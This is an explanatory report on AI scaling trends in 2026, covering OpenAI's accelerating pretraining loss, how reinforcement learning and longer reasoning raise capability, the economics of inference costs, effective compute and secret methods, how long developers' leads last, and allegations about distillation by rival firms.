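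In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) soon analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times for this speed-up, depending on how one fits the trend.

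The ratio is so unsteady because its denominator, the early slope, is tiny. If that slope were 0.040 instead of 0.022, the same fall in 2026 would be about four times as fast as the early one. The early decline was also uneven. The early line drops by only about 0.08 from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was that large. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss.

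A forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. A model at 0.76 would reach the middle of Pachocki's window in five to six months at the recent rate, but would take more than three years at the earlier rate.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two curves use different scales, so only their shapes can be compared.

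### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses that it does not capture the effects of later training. Large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of how models with similar losses can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their losses as roughly equal but their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as 127 and 149. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's own table has slightly different scores for the two models, about 129 and 147. The gap of 18 to 22 points is more than a year's progress at the recent pace of the frontier, and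 it came mostly from reinforcement learning.

One pair of models can't show how common this is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure it using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted each model's ECI score to its base model's loss and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%) would have happened without any fall in loss.

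Models with lower loss did score higher in the fit, so loss is still quite informative about ability. But the fit also implies that any rule for converting loss into ability goes out of date within a year or so, which is a problem for proposals to use loss as a limit on development. Ivanov cautions that the 52% may not apply to closed frontier models. The fit covers only nineteen models from a handful of companies, and work done after pretraining seems to account for far more than half of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

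### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but METR's chart plots loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining still brings gains, and asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company moved quickly along its old curve by using more compute or shifted the curve with better methods.

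Under the 2020 scaling law, which has a compute exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute. This is only a rough estimate, because the exponent comes from web text and the calculation assumes that the whole loss is reducible. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which is far too slow to explain the fall in loss, since nearly all of it happened in 2026. But three years of that growth, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, would multiply compute by 125, so the total improvement is not unusual, although it came surprisingly late.

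This favours the explanation that gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, calls the null hypothesis to beat. In this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI then had a backlog of ordinary research improvements and a lot of unused computing power, and used both in a few quick steps. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run of three or four months.

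Two other facts fit the explanation that one company was catching up. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so the first part of the 2026 "acceleration" returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with one very large model. Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling before 2026, also shows a weaker break. The explanation relies on industry reports of OpenAI's failures, and the commenter does not claim it is definitely true.

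Others suspect that AI systems are now speeding up the research itself. The best evidence concerns Anthropic. In early November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study based on unusual access to the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold requires that capabilities be advancing at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even for those who saw that evidence, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

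In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation of Anthropic's speed-up, which is that Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because agents were not yet good enough.

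That argument weakens the case for AI-assisted research at Anthropic, but it can't explain OpenAI's losses, because reinforcement learning barely changes them. AI assistance could well have helped to lower those losses. OpenAI's engineers had capable coding agents by early 2026, and the loss curve would look the same whether agents helped to fix a stalled training programme or engineers fixed it unaided. Nothing published so far shows which happened. The difference matters for forecasts because a catch-up ends when the backlog is used up, and the loss should then fall more slowly in 2027, while research that AI speeds up could keep the recent slope or steepen it. Pachocki says a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is possible as early as 2027, but he doesn't predict one.

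The break could also be partly a measurement artifact. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, but OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary generally means fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress made between 2023 and 2025, making the early slope too flat. But since the switch came in 2024, it would not create a fall in 2026. Correcting for it could therefore shrink the factor of seven without changing the recent slope.

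OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. This makes the absolute losses uncertain but distorts comparisons between models less, because an unusually easy or hard file affects all of them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. One objection, which Ivanov links to Ord, is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code improves faster than their general ability. Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, corrected for tokenizers, and got similar results on all three. The objection is therefore less likely to be serious, although none of the models were OpenAI's. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its models' losses on ordinary prose.

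Real catching-up is the best-supported of these explanations because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and GPT-4.5. A tokenizer effect could exaggerate the break without producing it.

### Why benchmark scores show no such break

Scores on broad capability indices did not rise faster in 2026, although one would expect them to if OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 the following July, a gain of about 13 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the frontier as a whole has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, while non-reasoning models had gained 6. Scores therefore sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, but not in 2026, when it fell sharply.

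Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a short research note on 5 December. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much use they make of a long output. A model that has learned to reason over thousands of tokens, checking and correcting itself, can score far higher than another model with the same base loss. The balance between these two strengths has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's own index don't limit output tokens, so both strengths raise the score. Gains from longer reasoning could have raised the index through 2025 and gains from pretraining through 2026, while the total gain stayed steady.

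The note is a hypothesis, and METR says such notes receive less review than its reports. An older result from Epoch AI is consistent with it. Progress on three of the four capability measures Epoch examined sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, allows only five submissions and no outside tools, so a model can improve its score less by working longer. One could test METR's explanation by scoring OpenAI's models with a strict limit on output. If the explanation is right, scores should stay nearly flat up to GPT-5.2 and then rise steeply.

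Equal steps in loss need not produce equal steps in ECI, because the index is built from benchmarks with a maximum score and its units are a statistical convention. A change in loss of 0.1 near 0.76 may correspond to a larger or smaller change in ECI than the same change near 0.91.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had already learned the limits of a lower loss with GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the team judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out internal code, because questions from public benchmarks often appear in training text and inflate the scores. The run succeeded by that standard. More scale brought a lower loss, as the scaling law predicts, and OpenAI's ordinary models took another year to match it. The model was also better for users, scoring 137.6 on the Epoch AI index, almost nine points above the first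 GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 was also slow and very expensive to run. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model that scored 137.5, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers. It did so in July, less than five months after GPT-4.5's launch. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1. OpenAI had gained nine points over GPT-4o by building a much larger model, and eighteen by applying reinforcement learning to a model with about the same loss as GPT-4o.

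## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning

OpenAI made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, at about the same pretraining loss, by spending compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and on longer reasoning when people use the model. The RL uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. RL and longer reasoning both became central to frontier development in 2024.

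### What developers scale and what they measure

In RL, the model trains on answers it generates itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), based on work done largely at Meta, describes a typical setup. At each training step, the model generates 16 answers to each of 48 maths problems, and a checking program gives each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1. The training algorithm subtracts the average of a problem's 16 rewards from each reward. It then makes the tokens in answers with positive results more probable and those in answers with negative results less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer gets +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore needs problems that the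 model can already solve some of the time.

| | What grows | What researchers measure | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | parameters and text | loss on new text | power law, falling to a floor |
| RL | answers written and graded in training | share of held-out problems solved | S-curve, rising to a ceiling |
| Longer reasoning | tokens written per task | share of test problems solved | nearly straight against the logarithm of tokens, S-shaped over a wide range |

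OpenAI published the first curves of both kinds with o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard American maths contest for school students, against RL compute in one chart and against the compute used in thinking in another. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes without numbers, but according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), each spans roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more RL, and from about 20% to 80% with longer thinking.

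A straight line on a chart with compute on a log scale means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points to the score. Repeated guessing can also produce a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* concludes that o1 probably does better than repeated guessing, but that OpenAI's charts give little evidence of this.

### The S-shaped curve for RL

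OpenAI's charts contained no formula. Khatri and colleagues supplied one a year later, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip):

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the curve's ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For the largest run, B was about 1.7. With that value, the model has made 2% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 76% at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement therefore falls within a hundredfold range of compute, and more of the same training beyond that range adds almost nothing.

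The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely, towards a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law did badly on the same data. It implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but when the team left out a little more of the early data, its predicted ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

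The forecast by Khatri and colleagues extrapolates much less far than those in pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, whereas Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half. A developer using their method has to complete half the run before it can predict the result. The run was also small by frontier standards, since a thousand chips could finish it in about four days. The forecast concerns problems much like those in training, although scores on AIME also rose steadily.

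The curve is more useful for choosing between training methods, which the team compared in runs of up to 16,000 hours. Some methods led when trained with little compute but levelled off below their rivals. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute.

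### How far the curves carry over

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) includes RL curves for a released model. The success rate on training problems rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, and accuracy on unseen tasks also rises smoothly. This is compatible with the S-curve, whose middle section looks straight on a logarithmic axis, but a line that is still straight can't show where the ceiling lies. Meta also measures compute in steps, although the compute used per step changes with the length of the answers.

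Other results from 2026 are less regular. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. The team used S-curves and straight lines to forecast results later in training, and the accuracy of the forecasts depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject tested. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve that fits maths results well will also fit results in legal work or running a business.

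In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made forecasts that held at up to a hundred times more compute, though for agents that play video games, not for language models. The game scores were too erratic to extrapolate, so the team rated the agents by Elo, the chess rating system, based on which of two agents scored higher in the same game. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would outscore the other nearly four times in five. But the best model size in one game did not grow steadily with compute, and the team doubts that every RL environment has a scaling law.

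Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Cheng and colleagues usually found that the trained model solved more problems than the base model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, however, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Greater reliability alone is valuable to a developer. If RL raises the chance of success on a checkable task from 10% to 50%, the expected number of attempts falls from ten to two.

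### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Toby Ord, of Oxford University, has argued since 2025 that these gains will soon become too expensive. Part of his case, set out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is that a model can learn far less from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that in pretraining, a well-trained model, which can guess most of the text, still gets about 3 bits from each token. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and 0.000001 for one with a million. Ord estimates that, overall, RL reduces the information a model gets by a factor of between 1,000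 and 1,000,000.

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, so training a model to be very reliable is even slower.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial marks would convey more, and that some information is worth more than other information. Success at a task, for example, usually matters more than the exact wording of a hasty web comment. The last point matters because, in the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss of 1.97 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, and all but about 0.2 bits of that is irreducible. Counting only those 0.2 bits makes Ord's ratio more than ten times smaller, though it would still be about 2,000 for answers of 10,000 tokens.

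In the o1 charts, the line for RL is about half as steep as the line for longer thinking, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Developers could make such large increases because they started with almost no RL compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

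Ord (2025) also tried to separate the gains from RL at a fixed answer length from the gains from longer answers. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, he examined an early reasoning model that gained 34 percentage points on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Six of those points came from RL at the original length, and the other 28, or 82% of the gain, came from answers up to 30 times as long. He attributed 63% and 92% of the gains on two other benchmarks to longer answers. Customers must pay for the longer answers every time they use the model.

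### The replies, and the models of 2026

Epoch AI accepts that RL works largely by making long answers useful, and that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve a result. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. Better chips contribute to this, as does distillation, in which developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true rate may be lower.

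Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported because Ord read it from a few dots on charts without numbers. Better methods can change the slope as well. Khatri and colleagues found that the best recipe they compared improved more than twice as steeply as a widely used older one, though their comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for judging a model's running cost against the cost of human labour on the same task. A model doing ten hours' worth of human work will naturally use more tokens than one doing ten minutes' worth. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. On METR's software tasks, successful runs near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of a human's pay, and that share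 did not rise as models improved. This answers the worry that AI labour is becoming less affordable, but it doesn't show that RL training is efficient.

The models of 2026 support parts of both positions. Ord's 2025 essay treated the era of scaling up pretraining as over, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, which contradicts that view for at least one company. Ord's view of longer answers holds up better, provided METR's explanation of OpenAI's progress through 2025 is right. Muse Spark also gets its best results from a mode that runs several agents in parallel, which scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

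During reinforcement learning, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. This suggests that a developer can use training to reduce the compute needed for today's performance, and will then use part of the saving for more reasoning.

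In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026, so the frontier's steady gains this year do not count against his forecast. On persistence, Epoch AI's argument is the better basis for planning, because Epoch measured how the price of reaching a fixed score fell, while Ord's split comes from early reasoning models. The 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to base a budget on.

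### From one training bill to a bill for every task

A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning on every task. Take a hypothetical model that costs $0.10 per task but fails too often. The developer could get the same improvement either by spending another $300 million on training or by letting the model write ten times as many tokens, which would add $0.90 per task.

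| Number of tasks | Extra training | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $300 million | $0.9 million |
| 333 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 10 billion | $300 million | $9 billion |

For a popular chatbot, the extra training is far cheaper than longer reasoning. For a million tasks in the developer's own laboratory, longer reasoning costs less than a three-hundredth as much as the extra training, and it is available immediately. If the cost of reasoning falls fivefold in a year, the extra charge per task drops to $0.18 and the break-even point rises to about 1.7 billion tasks. In practice the two costs are connected, because a model usually needs RL before it can make good use of ten times as many tokens.

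This gives developers a reason to sell the same model at several levels of effort. Most questions don't justify the longest reasoning, but a customer with a valuable problem may pay many times the ordinary price for that reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Think, OpenAI's GPT Pro and Muse Spark's parallel mode offer the highest levels of effort. Parallel agents add effort without making the customer wait much longer for an answer.

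A developer can use more capability internally than it sells. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. With costs falling tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A customer who values the work at $500 has to wait two years, but a company that values it at $50,000 can have it done immediately. Frontier developers are in that company's position with their own research, where a better training method might save hundreds of millions of dollars. They also pay no seller's margin on the computing. A developer can therefore get much more from a model than ordinary customers see, which also weakens the training-compute thresholds discussed in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*.

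This spending does not make up for a poor pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tested the connection with chess, where they could vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. A smaller test with a language model trained on maths showed the same pattern.

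Small compute budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak model. For larger budgets, the team's fitted law put the best share for RL at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters, rising to 28% for one with 680 million. If frontier models behave similarly, OpenAI's lower pretraining losses should bring a second gain, because RL would start from a better model and improve it more per unit of compute.

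## How long a lead lasts and why developers race

A developer can get ahead of its rivals by spending more compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, or by finding better ways to use the compute it has. The source of the lead affects how long it lasts. Any rival with enough money can buy compute. Methods cost little to copy, but a developer may be able to keep them secret.

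### Effective compute

Effective compute combines both kinds of advantage in one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods and data since a reference date. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need only a third as much compute as 2024 methods to get the same result, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP by 2024 standards.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain more exactly. If an old recipe reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new recipe reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. The gain depends on C because a method that saves half the compute in a small run may save 90% of it in a large one, or may save none.

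The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the reference method. For example, a series of ever larger models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its efficiency relative to them doesn't grow. Relative to LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, the efficiency of the same models seems to grow by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get bigger. A figure for effective compute therefore means little unless the reference method is stated.

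Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, distinguishes the amount of computation in a scaling law from the time, power and chips needed to carry it out. Cheaper or better chips let a developer afford more training compute, but they don't change what a given amount of it achieves.

### Compute or secret methods

Three researchers at MIT have tried to measure how much each source contributes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted this equation:

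ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period term captures methods that the whole field came to share. The developer term captures whatever one company does better in all its models, and the remainder captures what is specific to a single model.

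Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The period term rose by 0.692, and dividing a term by 0.789 converts it into powers of ten of compute, which gives 10^0.877, or 7.5. The differences between developers were larger. Among smaller models, the most efficient developers needed as little as 1/61 of the compute that the least efficient needed for the same score.

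At the frontier, compute mattered far more than methods. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. By the fitted equation, that much compute alone should have added 2.9. Progress shared across developers added 0.7 and OpenAI's general advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

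The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate and may be much too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's rough figure for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, compute would have added about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

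The evidence on secret methods at the frontier is weaker. The estimate for OpenAI's developer term corresponds to about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the error is wide enough to allow anything from a fifth to several hundred times. The estimate for Anthropic is just as uncertain. The study also leaves out reasoning models because the team had no data on how much compute those models use to reason. It therefore can't show which developer had better methods for reinforcement learning, the source of most of o3's advantage over GPT-4o.

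Below the frontier, better methods have sharply reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold. The model at the end of that comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down copy of a larger Nvidia model, and the compute figure is too small to include training the original. Some of the apparent efficiency of small models therefore comes from compute used earlier to train larger ones.

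### Why experiments at different scales disagree

Experiments can separate the gains from better data and better model design, which the regression does not. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, they found that the newer text was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found, spread over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the two periods, comes to about 3.5 times a year.

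One reason for the difference is that Patel and Han measured performance by the average of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They could not compare losses because they were changing the training text itself. Another reason is that their runs were small, since 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less in large models, which have room to absorb mediocre pages as well as good ones. Better designs probably matter more than their figure suggests, because much of the design research was meant to prevent failures in large runs that don't occur in small ones.

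Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods improve efficiency mainly at large scale. In their experiments, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the curves imply a gain of about 350 times. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change that figure a great deal. But it is plausible that the gain grows with scale, which favours whoever is already ahead. A developer with more compute gets more from the same published method and can discover methods that look useless in small runs.

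The startup Magic is the best counterexample. By its own measurements, it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. A run costing about $4 million then beat every open base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that getting the same result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. The compute saving varied with the test text, from 45-fold on research papers and 48-fold on private code to 127-fold on worked maths problems. Magic chose its training data for coding and AI research and gave less weight to subjects such as local news, so a general-purpose developer would probably gain less. Magic also compared itself only with open models, and OpenAI or Google may have made many of the same improvements years ago.

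Magic attributes its efficiency to tens of changes in model design, training and data, whose gains multiply. Such an advantage is hard to lose all at once, because a departing employee or a published paper might reveal a few of the changes but seldom all of them. Magic also reports that many tricks that help tiny models do nothing for big ones, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues.

Together, the results suggest that compute explains most of the frontier's long-term progress, while secret methods can separate two developers by a factor of ten or more at a given moment. The factor of ten has less support because it rests on one company's charts and a regression with little data on closed models.

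### Whether smaller budgets catch up

A developer with a fixed budget still improves, because chips get cheaper and methods spread. According to a 2025 argument from an MIT group, known as "meek models inherit the earth", this is enough for the developer to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows that whether it catches up depends on how one measures performance.

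Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, while a developer on a fixed budget gets threefold growth a year from hardware and shared methods alone. Both start with a reducible loss of 1, which is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.15.

| Years | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Difference | Follower's loss ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
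| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 37 |

The difference in loss peaks after about four years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. But the ratio in the last column also keeps growing, and for some purposes the ratio matters more. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. If error rates fall in proportion to the loss, the leader in year 20 can complete tasks 37 times as long as the follower can.

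Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Chess shows both cases. The best programs may keep improving for a long time, but a program on a cheap phone already beats every human player, so the extra strength makes no difference against humans.

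Even a small gap can decide a competition. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it however close the scores are, so developers have a good reason to race for a lead that is shrinking. The theorem also allows for a very long wait, and it assumes that some progress in methods continues to reach everyone.

### Turning a lead into months

The time a rival needs to reach the leader's present level follows from the size of the lead and the rival's own growth:

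months = 12 × log(lead) / log(annual growth)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold lead lasts 5.7 months (12 × log₁₀ 3). A twofold lead lasts 3.6 months, and a tenfold lead lasts a year. Even Magic's fiftyfold figure, taken at face value, would give a lead of only 20 months. Tenfold growth is close to recent estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite annual growth of 4.1 times in the compute of notable models and 2.83 times in the efficiency of methods, or 11.6 times combined. At that rate, a threefold lead lasts 5.4 months.

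The leader keeps improving its models while rivals try to catch up, so it can stay the same number of months ahead for years as long as it can pay for each increase in scale. But if a developer with a six-month lead slows down to spend six months on extra safety work, it loses that lead unless its rivals do the same.

In the first months of 2026, the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch. In October 2025, it had estimated the lead at three months and 7 points. But the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the frontier advances in jumps. A new closed model can widen the gap in points overnight, even when the last closed model that open ones matched is only a few months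 old.

AI-assisted research might make leads longer. If a developer with a six-month lead doubled its pace for a year, as Anthropic recently has, while its rivals kept theirs, its lead would grow to 18 months, measured at the old pace. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit such a speed-up. Rivals can also buy access to many of the same AI tools, so the leader gains an exclusive advantage only from models it keeps to itself.

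### Copying through distillation and open weights

A rival can skip some of the work by training on the leader's output. Developers routinely train smaller models on the output of their own large ones, which is called distillation, and a rival can do something similar with any model it can query. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, against the owners' terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it makes their development much faster and cheaper.

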